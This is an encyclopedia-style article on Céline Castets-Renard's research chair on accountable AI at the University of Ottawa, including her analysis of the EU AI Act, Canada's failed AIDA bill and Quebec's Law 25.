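# Céline Castets-Renard and the University of Ottawa chair on accountable AI in a global context

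## The chair, its research programme and its partners

Céline Castets-Renard is a legal scholar who trained in France and now teaches in the Civil Law Section of the University of Ottawa's Faculty of Law. She studies how the law can hold companies and public bodies accountable for the artificial intelligence (AI) systems they build or use, and compares the approaches of the European Union, Canada, Quebec and the United States. On 1 January 2020 she took up the University Research Chair on Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context. She has since left it for a federal chair, the Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Law of Artificial Intelligence. A research chair of this kind is a fixed-term award to one professor that comes with research funding. It is not a department or institute, although students and collaborators often gather around it.

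### Accountability, before and after the fact

Accountability here means a duty to show evidence that one has met one's obligations, and to bear consequences if one has not. For example, before a bank starts using software to decide who gets a loan, the supplier can test whether it turns down women more often than men with the same income and debts, correct any fault and keep the records. Lawyers call this ex ante control. Ex post control comes once the software is in use, when a woman refused a loan can complain or sue, and a regulator can inspect the bank's files and fine it.

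Testing before launch and legal action afterwards each have a weakness that the other partly covers. An applicant sees only her own refusal and cannot tell that the software disfavours women in general, so without records from before the launch she may have little evidence to take to court. But a test before launch catches only the problems that testers thought to look for, and the software may behave differently on next year's applicants.

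Castets-Renard wants legal duties of both kinds because she does not think ethical principles are enough. In the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' podcast interview *Artificial Intelligence law* (2023), she said she considers whether a new technology disturbs rights that people already have and, if so, whether existing law is adequate. She thinks that for AI it often is not. A right to an explanation, for instance, is hard to honour when nobody fully understands how the system reached its decision. Opponents reply that it is too early to legislate and that general principles and good practice are enough for now. She suspects that people who say this would prefer to escape regulation. That may be true of some, but it does not answer the worry about premature rules. Her better reply is that legislators can set a minimum now and revise it as the technology changes.

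### From Toulouse to Ottawa

Her 2001 doctoral thesis was on copyright. She taught at Université Toulouse Capitole from 2002 to 2019, as a lecturer for ten years and then as a professor. She published one of the first French books on internet law in 2009, according to the biography on the chair's website (University of Ottawa, *Céline Castets-Renard*). In the United States, she was a Fulbright visiting professor at Fordham University's law school from 2017 to 2019 and a visiting fellow at Yale in 2018–2019. She joined Ottawa in July 2019, and her chair began six months later.

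The University of Ottawa awards its University Research Chairs to its own professors. Under the University of Ottawa's *URC* (2024) call for nominations, the holder of a regular chair receives $25,000 a year for five years, a modest total of $125,000. The holder can renew once, may negotiate release from one single-semester course a year, and has two more years after the chair ends to spend any remaining money. The terms in 2020 may have differed a little.

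The chair has gone by several names. The University of Ottawa used both "Accountable" and "Responsible" in its founding announcement, each time followed by "in a Global World". When it presented that year's new chairs together, it wrote "Global Context", the form Castets-Renard has generally used. Some of this variation comes from translation. The French *responsable* covers both English adjectives, and *responsabilité* is also the ordinary legal word for liability. The difference matters more in English, since a company can call its AI "responsible" without letting anyone else check it.

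### The founding programme

The 2020 programme had domestic and global parts. Castets-Renard proposed combining law and statistics to address discrimination by automated systems. Legislators and oversight authorities were only beginning to understand the problem, and the chair was to help them choose methods for detecting bias and criteria for deciding who is liable for it.

The global side of the research examined how AI affects human rights, humanitarian action and relations between states, which the University of Ottawa described as a largely unexplored field. The University wrote that "beneficial and universal AI is just a myth." The argument is that developing countries often lack the datasets needed to build systems that suit their own conditions, so the benefits of AI are likely to go elsewhere and widen the gap between countries.

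### Epidemic models and poorer countries

*COVID-19 and Accountable Artificial Intelligence in a Global Context* (Castets-Renard and Fournier-Tombs, 2020), the main publication on the global side, came out within months. It is an eight-page chapter in a University of Ottawa Press collection on the law and ethics of the pandemic. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs was then a data scientist working for the United Nations' humanitarian office and the World Bank, and later became the chair's coordinator.

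Much of the chapter is about how epidemiologists build their models. A typical model divides a population into compartments for people who are susceptible, exposed, infectious, and recovered or dead. At each step, a share of the people in one compartment moves to the next. The size of that share depends on assumptions about how often people meet and how badly the disease affects them. To test a school closure, the modeller lowers the number of contacts and sees how the peak of hospital cases changes. Castets-Renard and Fournier-Tombs note that governments then adopted such measures "often based solely on the model results".

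Castets-Renard and Fournier-Tombs object to what the assumptions leave out. An influential model from Imperial College London, which treated age as the main source of vulnerability, showed large benefits from distancing for the whole population, school closures and contact tracing. They point out that more than a third of Afghanistan's population was severely short of food, which the medical literature links to worse infection. A lockdown there could deepen hunger and so produce more severe cases, partly defeating its purpose. They argue that a model for a younger and hungrier country should therefore break the population down by malnutrition. This would also be more useful to a government because hunger, unlike age, is something it can reduce.

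The rest of the chapter deals with personal data. Castets-Renard and Fournier-Tombs write that aid recipients and refugee claimants have very little control over their data, and that few can give real consent. They cite a security firm's report that personal data helped to target dissidents in Syria, and cases in Yemen and elsewhere in which hackers diverted data that aid organisations had collected. They want protection for groups as well as individuals, because a table without names can still show where a persecuted minority lives. As remedies, they point to the work of the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data, which has issued guidelines on making data safe to publish and set up a peer review of models for humanitarian use.

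Castets-Renard and Fournier-Tombs make a good point about assumptions, but they did not test it by rerunning a model with malnutrition included, so it is not clear how much the advice to a government would have changed. The chapter's two halves are also in tension, because a model that sorts people by hunger and illness needs the kind of sensitive data about poor people that the second half warns against collecting carelessly. The chapter offers no way to weigh the need for this data against the need for care in collecting it. Guidelines and peer review are weak tools of accountability in the sense defined above, because a modeller may face no penalty for ignoring them.

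A larger project took up the same questions in Senegal and Mali. According to the University of Ottawa, its premise was that both countries had imported forecasts and control measures from richer ones without considering the local consequences. The team set out to model the spread of the disease in local conditions and to study whether people would accept tools such as contact-tracing apps and hospital triage software. It also aimed to help the two governments put AI ethics legislation in place. Castets-Renard took part in the launch webinar on 20 January 2021 (University of Ottawa, *Webinar to Launch the IDRC Research Project With Senegal and Mali*, 2021).

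The chair shared this project with other institutions and did not fund it. Sylvain Faye of Université Cheikh Anta Diop in Dakar led it, with a partner organisation in Bamako. According to *Using artificial intelligence to combat COVID-19 in Senegal and Mali*, an entry in Pandemic PACT's register of research grants, Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) provided about US$949,000 for 2020 to 2023, under a programme it ran with Sweden's aid agency. The register lists no publications from the grant, but such registers are often incomplete. Faye has continued to work in the field. *Advancing epidemic intelligence* (Faye, Diongue and colleagues, 2026) examines how ready Senegal's mpox surveillance is for forecasting with AI, but none of its sixteen authors was from Ottawa.

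### Ottawa, Toulouse and Quebec

Three institutions recur in Castets-Renard's work, and her relation to each is different.

The Centre for Law, Technology and Society (CLTS) is the University of Ottawa's research centre for technology law and policy. It dates from 2009 and, by its own count, has 24 full-time faculty members from law, social sciences, arts and engineering, along with more than 100 researchers and students. People cannot apply to join; the board invites them or a faculty member sponsors them. Castets-Renard, whose professorship is in the Faculty of Law, is a faculty member of the centre and can therefore sponsor researchers. Her doctoral student Amélie Turci is one of its graduate affiliates. Other members work on related subjects such as privacy and intellectual property.

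In Toulouse she has held a parallel chair, Law, Accountability and Social Trust in AI, at the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute (ANITI), which the French government funds. The technical side of her programme is more substantial there. Her co-chairs are Laurent Risser, who works on detecting and correcting bias in algorithms, and the computer scientist Sylvain Cussat-Blanc. ANITI describes the aim as moving past ethical principles to concrete legal requirements, and to tools for checking whether a system meets them. The chair's partners include a cancer centre, the Toulouse metropolitan authority and the Gendarmerie nationale, one of France's two national police forces. These partnerships give the researchers access to people who use such systems. But the chair also studies police surveillance, so readers of its work on policing should know that one of its partners is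 a police force.

The third is OBVIA, a Quebec observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology, funded by the province's research fund for society and culture. Castets-Renard co-led its stream on humanitarian action, international relations and human rights, which is close to the global side of her programme, and OBVIA published her 2020 report on facial recognition by police. The University of Ottawa's *Event* listing shows that OBVIA also helped organise a round table on Bill C-11, a federal privacy bill, where she spoke. The University presents her OBVIA role as part of her outside networks, separate from the chair.

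The chair's team overlaps with its projects and partners. The University of Ottawa's *Our team* page lists nine student research assistants for 2022–2023, mostly from the civil law programme, and several doctoral candidates, including Ronan Pons, who worked on the explanation of algorithmic decisions under joint supervision in Ottawa and Toulouse. It also lists a mathematician, Clément Bénesse, and a data scientist on the Senegal and Mali project. The page does not list their funders, and affiliations do not always indicate who they are. Anne-Sophie Hulin, who studies data governance, is listed there as a postdoctoral fellow at ANITI, but on ANITI's page as a postdoctoral fellow in Ottawa.

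The University chair's allocation of $25,000 a year is less than one postdoctoral salary. It probably supported student assistants, travel and events, but it could not have paid for a team of this size. The University of Ottawa also announced a separate four-year grant from the federal Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council for a study of AI law in Canada, the EU and the United States. That subject includes Castets-Renard's comparison of AIDA, Canada's proposed AI law, with the EU's AI Act. The University chair should therefore not be credited with funding everything that appeared under its name. Some of her roles were not research posts. In October 2023, for example, she joined the advisory board of AIGS Canada, a group that works on AI governance and safety.

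### The Canada Research Chair

The University announced her new chair in the autumn of 2024, as the five-year term of the old one was ending. The University of Ottawa's *Where AI meets law* is undated, but it refers to her 2023 book as last year's and to a European appointment "earlier this fall". In a separate notice, the University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard awarded Canada Research Chair in International and Comparative Law*, CLTS describes her as "previously" the University Research Chair. Her profile at the University's human rights centre, the University of Ottawa's *Céline Castets-Renard*, still lists the old chair as current.

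The two programmes have different funders and eligibility rules. Canada's three federal research councils run the Canada Research Chairs programme, which has up to $311 million a year to spend nationwide. Tier 1, the senior level, is for researchers regarded by their peers as world leaders. A Tier 1 term lasts seven years and can be renewed once.

The research plan has changed too. Castets-Renard intends to build a database of the risks AI creates, compare the laws and technical standards that different countries apply to them, and then use case studies to examine how those rules work for individuals and companies. She would then make recommendations to legislators. The case studies are the most promising part, because comparing legal texts cannot show whether a rule protects anybody. Humanitarian action and poorer countries, which were prominent in 2020, do not appear in the University of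 Ottawa's description of the new programme.

Castets-Renard gave her inaugural lecture on 27 February 2025. By then she was spending much of her time on work for the European Commission, which had made her a vice-chair of the working group on transparency and copyright for its first General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The code sets out how makers of models like those behind ChatGPT can meet their duties under the AI Act, and she was responsible for the copyright rules. In 2023 she had complained to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences that AI companies publicly ask for regulation while privately lobbying against it. The chair's web page for the lecture, *Conférence inaugurale de la Chaire de Recherche du Canada Niveau 1*, lists her meetings with companies about the code's second draft. She met Mistral AI on 6 January 2025, Google and OpenAI on 16 January, and Adobe on 28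 January. The list doesn't include what the companies asked for.

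## Proof of compliance before sale: her account of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI systems and models. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. It is the main example of ex ante control in Castets-Renard's work.

She and the Toulouse statistician Philippe Besse wrote about the Act in 2022, when it was still a proposal. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, a later article in Internet Policy Review, cites them when it describes the Act as an "ex ante accountability framework", in which suppliers must first prove that they comply with general requirements.

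### From classification to the CE mark

Under the Act, the company that develops the loan software in the earlier example is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. Most of the duties fall on the provider.

The provider has to work out whether its software counts as AI. In *L'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024), the published text of a talk in Montreal, Castets-Renard explains that the EU and Canada both first defined AI by listing techniques. Those lists included older expert systems, which she does not regard as AI. The later definitions are based on inference, meaning that the system works out from data how to produce predictions, recommendations, decisions or content. These definitions easily cover software that has learned from past loans to predict who will repay.

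The provider then looks for the right risk level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four. Most systems pose minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves them alone. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, mainly carry duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI. High-risk systems carry the main duties. At the top are uses that the EU considers unacceptable, and the Commission counts nine prohibited practices:

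- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public places
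- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

Castets-Renard recalls that the original proposal had four prohibitions and that the negotiators added four more. A ninth followed in 2026. She regretted that Canada's AIDA had no prohibitions.

Credit scoring is high-risk because it appears in Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that also includes sorting job applications and scoring exams. AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot. Some providers of Annex III systems can avoid the main duties by concluding that their system poses no significant risk. They must write down their reasons and register the system before sale, and authorities can ask for the assessment. The provider of the loan software cannot use this exemption because the software profiles individuals.

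The provider now has to build a file of evidence. It identifies known and foreseeable risks, such as wrongly refusing more women than men, and takes measures against them. It checks that its training data are relevant and representative enough for the purpose, and looks for bias in them. Its technical documentation has to show how the system meets each requirement, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The provider also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures that set out who in the company does what, from designing the system to handling complaints.

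Conformity assessment is the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The provider of the loan software carries it out itself. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently require an outside assessor, known as a notified body, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Whether a medical device or other regulated product needs one depends on the legislation for that product. After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which on loan software means that the provider has declared its own product compliant.

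Duties continue after the sale. The provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents, order corrections and impose fines. The EU's AI Office does this for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. A refused applicant can complain to the authority and ask the bank to explain the system's role in the decision. The Act therefore includes some ex post control, but the evidence for it comes largely from the file that the provider assembled before the sale.

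### How standards turn the law into a checklist

Many of the Act's requirements are general. A provider may reasonably ask, for example, what counts as "sufficiently representative" data for loans in Portugal. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail.

The Commission first asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards bodies, to write a standard. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. For the data requirement, a standard might require steps that an engineer can check off, such as recording where the data came from, comparing each group's share of the data with its share of real applicants, and documenting what the provider did about any gap. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, and a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

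Providers do not have to use the standard, but one that chooses another method must make its own case that the method is good enough. That costs more and is riskier, so most will probably follow the standard where one exists. In practice, the people who write the standard will therefore decide much of what the law requires.

### The argument for acting before sale

In the 2024 text Castets-Renard defends this model against one that relies mainly on rights for individuals. Her argument has four steps:

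1. Some of the harm that AI causes cannot be repaired.
2. Rights that individuals enforce help only after a system is in use and someone has suffered harm.
3. Charters of fundamental rights give people little direct protection against private companies.
4. The law should therefore impose duties on companies before they put a system on the market.

She gives no example of irreparable harm, but one would be a family losing a house because a bank wrongly refused them a mortgage. The family may win damages years later, but by then someone else lives there.

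Her point about individual rights is true of lawsuits, but she overstates it when she uses privacy legislation as her example. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people rights and also requires organisations to assess the impact of risky data processing before they begin. Her more precise claim is that a law built on rights would impose few duties in advance, which is a difference of degree.

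She points out that the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms covers only "vertical" relations, between the state and individuals, so a loan applicant cannot rely on it against a private bank. The EU's Charter ranks at the top of its legal order, but she thinks its rights protect people in practice only once ordinary legislation has turned them into concrete duties. The gap in protection is smaller than this suggests, because human rights statutes in Canada and equality directives in the EU do bind private lenders, and the EU's Court of Justice has applied the EU Charter's ban on discrimination directly between private parties. But Castets-Renard's argument about timing still holds, because these laws mostly depend on someone complaining, and applicants who see only their own refusal have little reason to do so.

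She adds that companies benefit from knowing the rules before they launch a product. That is true only if the rules are clear by then, and many were unclear in 2026.

The argument is a good reason to impose some duties before sale, but it doesn't settle what those duties should be or who should check that companies have met them. The main criticisms of the Act concern these two points.

### Product-safety law and fundamental rights

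Legislators took the AI Act's risk-based approach from product safety, where companies show compliance before sale, as they do with medicines. Castets-Renard reports that some legal scholars think this approach suits AI badly, because AI performs cognitive tasks and can infringe rights such as equality and privacy. She partly agrees that the fit may be poor, but replies that relying directly on fundamental rights would protect people even less.

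That is a fair answer to anyone who wants to rely on charters and lawsuits alone, but not to a critic who also wants duties before sale and doubts that product-safety methods can measure respect for rights. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the CE mark and harmonised standards had never before been used to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

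Suppose the loan software approves 60% of men and 52% of women. A standard can require the provider to measure and record that gap, but deciding whether eight points is too much, or whether differences in income excuse it, requires a judgment about what equality demands. A toy safety standard can set a limit for lead because scientists can study how much lead harms a child, but no such study can determine the acceptable gap in loan approvals. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) say in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* that concepts such as fairness and transparency cannot be applied without answering "hard normative questions".

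The harm also depends on the customer. The same software can do little harm in a bank where staff review every refusal, and much more in one that automatically refuses applicants below a certain score. The provider can foresee some of this and write instructions, but it does not control how the bank uses the software. Medicines raise the same problem, which is one reason doctors prescribe them and regulators keep monitoring them after approval. Control before sale is still defensible despite the objection, but a CE mark is weak evidence that nobody's rights have suffered.

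### Who writes the standards and who checks

If standards settle questions about equality, it matters who sits on the committee that writes them. In *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*, Kroet (2025) describes a count by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group. Of JTC 21's 143 members, 55% represented companies (54) or consultancies (24). Almost a quarter of these corporate representatives came from US companies. Their presence is not surprising, since companies have much of the technical knowledge. The count also cannot show whose wording ended up in the standards.

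A complainant told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the Commission had not required the standards bodies to disclose who the committee's members were or whose interests they represented. Minutes of the committee's meetings were not public either. The Ombudsman's office opened an inquiry, and on 27 November 2026 Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

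The Commission requests the standards, its officials take part in JTC 21, and no standard gains legal effect until the Commission accepts it. If the standards neglect fundamental rights, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" instead. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to the first AI Act standard from the beginning. A loan applicant cannot judge how well these safeguards work without seeing JTC 21's papers.

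Self-assessment raises a similar concern. Castets-Renard uses medicines as her example of the product-safety model, but a regulator must examine a drug company's evidence before the drug is approved. The provider of loan software examines its own evidence, and an authority may not look at the file until something has gone wrong. Standards can reduce outside checking further. Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessor if they follow harmonised standards. Under those laws, manufacturers can also skip the assessor for a product containing high-risk AI if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

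There are practical reasons for self-assessment. Europe has few bodies able to assess AI, and requiring outside review of every recruitment or credit system would cause long queues. Self-assessment is also better than none, because a company that signs a false declaration leaves a record that an authority can use against it. But the system depends on authorities having enough staff to examine the files.

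The 2024 text is about when duties should begin and does not address either concern. An advocate of independent audits could accept its whole argument. Castets-Renard knows the debate about standards well, having been one of the two reviewers of Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis on the subject, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). A position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute, *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, argues for more independent and participatory oversight of both standards and assessments. Such oversight would fit her argument and bring the Act closer to the medicines model she cites.

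### The Act after the digital omnibus

The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. Many member states were also late in setting up their authorities.

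On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus on AI. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are late again. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

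| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
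| High-risk uses in Annex III, including credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The omnibus changed some of the duties as well as the dates. Small, medium-sized and somewhat larger companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. AI in machinery now falls largely under the separate law on machines. The new prohibition covers systems intended to make the banned images, as well as systems that foreseeably can make them and lack reasonable safeguards.

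Some critics wanted more than a delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus was mostly cosmetic and only bought time. She is right that a delay does not improve a badly designed duty. But the official reasons for the delay concern missing standards and authorities, which make even a well-designed duty hard to meet.

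The first standard, EN 18286, is now ready and covers the quality management system. It gives companies a clearer way to organise their work and show that they have done so, but good procedures can still produce a system that treats women unfairly. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates the standard's effect when it presents it as a change to everything. The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The other standards were still in development that month. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft in July, as the law firm Paul Weiss noted.

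There are no harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any. Their makers can use the code of practice that Castets-Renard helped to write, but following it does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would.

Little has changed so far for the woman refused a loan. Until December 2027 she has to rely mainly on data protection and equality law, including the after-the-fact remedies that Castets-Renard considers insufficient. Even then, the new duties may not cover the software that refused her. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, but those for private banks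 have no final deadline.

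## Canadian and Quebec AI law compared with the European model

Canada has no general law on AI. The federal government tried to pass one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), but the bill died in January 2025. The remaining rules are a directive for federal departments, Quebec's privacy legislation, and older privacy and human rights laws that apply whether or not AI is involved. Castets-Renard assessed the Canadian rules in a 2023 article for Policy Options with Anne-Sophie Hulin, by then a law professor at the Université de Sherbrooke. She discussed them again in the 2024 talk in which she defended the EU's model.

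### The federal directive

The 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, for example by sorting applications for temporary resident visas. Before using a system, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about the system and its likely effects on people. The answers produce a score that puts the system at one of four impact levels. Higher levels carry more duties, and at the top two a human must make the final decision.

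Castets-Renard and Hulin describe the Directive as Canada's first move to oversee AI, but they don't think it is enough. It is a policy, not a statute, so the government can change it without a vote in Parliament. It also leaves out criminal matters and some federal bodies, such as the Canada Revenue Agency.

CIPPIC, a public-interest technology law clinic based at CLTS, makes a similar complaint in *Planned Obsolescence*, its report on AIDA (Liauw and Krishnamurthy, 2023). The report points out that the Directive did not stop the federal police, the RCMP, from secretly using Clearview AI's facial recognition software in breach of the Privacy Act. This is better evidence that the Directive is narrow than that its assessments fail, because the Directive covers administrative decisions and searching for a suspect's face is not clearly one.

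### AIDA and the division of powers

In June 2022 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced Bill C-27. Two of its three parts dealt with privacy, and the third, AIDA, surprised almost everyone. Teresa Scassa, another University of Ottawa law professor, told MPs that the government had held no public consultation beforehand and took nine months to explain its approach (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #27 for Industry and Technology*).

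AIDA required whoever was responsible for an AI system to work out whether it was "high-impact". If it was, they had to assess the risks of harm and biased output, reduce those risks and monitor whether their measures worked. Harm could be physical, psychological or economic. Biased output meant an unjustified disadvantage on a ground listed in the Canadian Human Rights Act, such as sex or race. But the bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. Castets-Renard called this version "a little empty".

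The Canadian constitution limited AIDA's scope. The provinces regulate employment and most private contracts, while Parliament controls criminal law and trade across provincial or national borders. AIDA therefore applied only to AI in international and interprovincial trade. It would probably not have covered a tool that a Montreal company built and sold only within Quebec.

AIDA also relied on criminal penalties. Castets-Renard accepts that these can look excessive, but says the division of powers very probably explains them. She and Hulin put the maximum fine at $25 million or 5% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater. The bill reserved that maximum for the most serious offences, such as knowingly releasing a system that later causes serious harm. The limit for breaches of the ordinary duties was $10 million or 3%.

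Her explanation is only partly convincing. AIDA also provided for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, and the federal privacy bill of 2026 relies on them much more heavily. Parliament could probably have relied less on criminal law in AIDA too.

### The minister's amendments

Both Castets-Renard and Hulin and CIPPIC wanted the statute itself to say which systems were high-impact. In November 2023 Champagne sent MPs a long set of amendments, with an explanatory guide (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023)). They listed seven classes of high-impact use:

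- employment decisions, including recruitment
- decisions about whether to provide someone with a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification, and assessment of a person's behaviour or state of mind
- moderation and ranking of content on online platforms
- health care and emergency services, except medical devices
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- help for police officers in their law enforcement work.

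Castets-Renard found the list very similar to the EU's, apart from the class for online content, which the EU regulates through its Digital Services Act.

The amendments also divided duties between companies. The first company to put a high-impact system on the market had to assess its effects, test the measures meant to reduce risk, make human oversight possible and keep records. The company operating the system had to monitor it, publish a plain description and stop using it if it caused serious harm. General-purpose systems needed a third-party assessment before release, but high-impact systems did not.

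The amended bill gave the critics only part of what they had asked for. Cabinet could add or remove classes of high-impact systems by regulation, and most of the duties applied "in accordance with the regulations", which had not been written and which Castets-Renard and Hulin had expected to take at least two years. A company could have learned from the bill that its recruitment software was high-impact, but not how to test it. The AI Act leaves similar gaps for standards bodies to fill, whereas in Canada the government would have filled them. Voters can control a government more easily, but Castets-Renard and Hulin warned that this approach gives the executive a great deal of power.

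### Prohibitions, public bodies and the commissioner

The amendments still did not prohibit any category of AI use. Castets-Renard considered this a serious omission because she thought it left people less protected and missed a chance to say which uses are contrary to Canada's values. AIDA would have let the minister shut down a system that posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, but only case by case, so a company planning to sell social scoring software could not have known in advance that Canada would reject it.

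Copying the EU's prohibitions into AIDA would have achieved less in Canada than in Europe, because AIDA did not apply to federal institutions. A ban on live facial recognition by police could have stopped a company from selling the software, but not the RCMP from building its own. CIPPIC wanted AIDA to cover the public sector for similar reasons. The government replied that the Canadian Charter and the Directive already bind federal bodies, and that AIDA would apply to systems they buy from companies. By Castets-Renard's reasoning, the Charter is a poor substitute because people usually invoke it after the harm has occurred.

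The commissioner who was to enforce AIDA would have worked inside the industry department. Ana Brandusescu, who researches AI governance at McGill University, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a department that both promotes and regulates AI will inevitably favour commercial interests. She wanted other departments to help redraft the law. The amendments would have let the commissioner order audits, enter premises and test systems, but only the minister could have ordered a company to correct or withdraw a system.

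Castets-Renard agreed that the commissioner had too little power, and she also thought the $5 million that the 2024 federal budget gave the office for a year was not enough. The amount matters less than the office's structure, because an office with no law to enforce yet doesn't need many staff. Even a well-funded commissioner would have had to ask the minister before a harmful product could be taken off the market.

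### Critics who wanted no AIDA at all

The need to regulate AI was still disputed in Canada, although Castets-Renard said in 2024 that it was hardly in dispute any more. Bianca Wylie, who works on public-interest technology, asked the committee to remove AIDA from the bill. She said that if it became law the next day, "nothing substantial would happen". Because using AI in a hospital raises different problems from using it to plan bus routes, she wanted the people who work in such places to help write the rules. Alexandre Shee, an executive at an AI company, wanted MPs to pass the bill but add disclosure duties about the workers who label training data, often for very low pay.

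Wylie is right that a duty to "mitigate risk" means little until someone applies it to a particular job. But rules for hospitals and bus routes can be added to a general duty to test and keep records. Her stronger complaint was about the process. The minister said he had held roughly 300 meetings after tabling the bill. An MP who was at the same meeting as Wylie counted 216 of those with what he described as basically big business and 28 with academics.

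The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, feared that AIDA would slow innovation. In its *Comments to the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee*, ITIF asks the government to start over and strengthen existing laws instead. It discusses Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which supporters of AI regulation often cite. Amazon's developers found that the tool penalised women, and the company dropped it in 2017 without having used it to evaluate applicants. ITIF concludes that a new law would not have improved the outcome.

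That is true of Amazon, which had the staff to look for the fault and a reputation to protect. It doesn't help much with a small vendor that never tests its product, or with the employers who buy it and cannot inspect the code.

ITIF has a better point about the breadth of the seven classes. A family phone repair shop that used AI to decide which customers to serve first based on the parts in stock would have been in the same class as an insurer using AI to price life insurance. The department said that low-risk uses would need only minimal measures, but the bill contained no exemption like the one in the AI Act. Adding one would have met the objection and spared small firms some of the costs that worry ITIF, which cites an EU study putting them at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product.

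### Quebec's Law 25 and its plans for AI

Quebec has gone further than the federal government in regulating automated decisions. Since September 2023, Law 25, its 2021 privacy reform, has regulated organisations that use personal information to make decisions based exclusively on automated processing. The organisation must tell the person that the decision was automated by the time it announces the result. If the person asks, it must also disclose the information it used and the main reasons and factors behind the decision. The person can then put their case to an employee who can review the decision.

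The duty to tell people about automated decisions without being asked is important. Bill C-27's privacy provisions offered an explanation only on request. One witness, quoted on openparliament.ca, objected that people refused a credit card may not know software was involved and so have no reason to ask.

Law 25 still leaves out much of what the AI Act covers. It regulates organisations that handle personal information, so it may not apply to a company that only writes the software. A framework law on AI could fill that gap. In 2023 Castets-Renard and Hulin wrote that a Quebec bill was taking shape, but saw no sign that the province wanted to work on it with Ottawa. The province's innovation council recommended such a law in February 2024. *Trouver le juste équilibre*, a survey by the law firm Osler written after AIDA died, still uses Law 25 as its Quebec example.

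### One CV-screening tool under four sets of rules

Suppose an Ontario company sells a CV-screening tool to a clothing retailer in Montreal. The tool scores 400 applications for a manager's job, and the recruiter opens only the top 50. One candidate ranks 180th because she took four years off to raise children. The table shows how each set of rules would treat her case, with the retailer in Lyon instead of Montreal for the AI Act.

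| Rules | Before the tool is used | After the rejection | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | The vendor checks for bias, documents the tool and declares that it complies | The retailer must explain the tool's role if she asks | Main duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| AIDA, as amended | The vendor assesses the tool's effects and tests its safeguards | AIDA gives her no right to an explanation, but the commissioner can audit the companies | Never became law |
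| Law 25 | The retailer assesses the effect on privacy | If the decision was fully automated, she gets notice, reasons on request and a chance of human review | In force |
| Existing federal law | No duty specific to AI | No remedy against this employer under federal privacy or human rights law | In force, mainly for employers such as banks and airlines |

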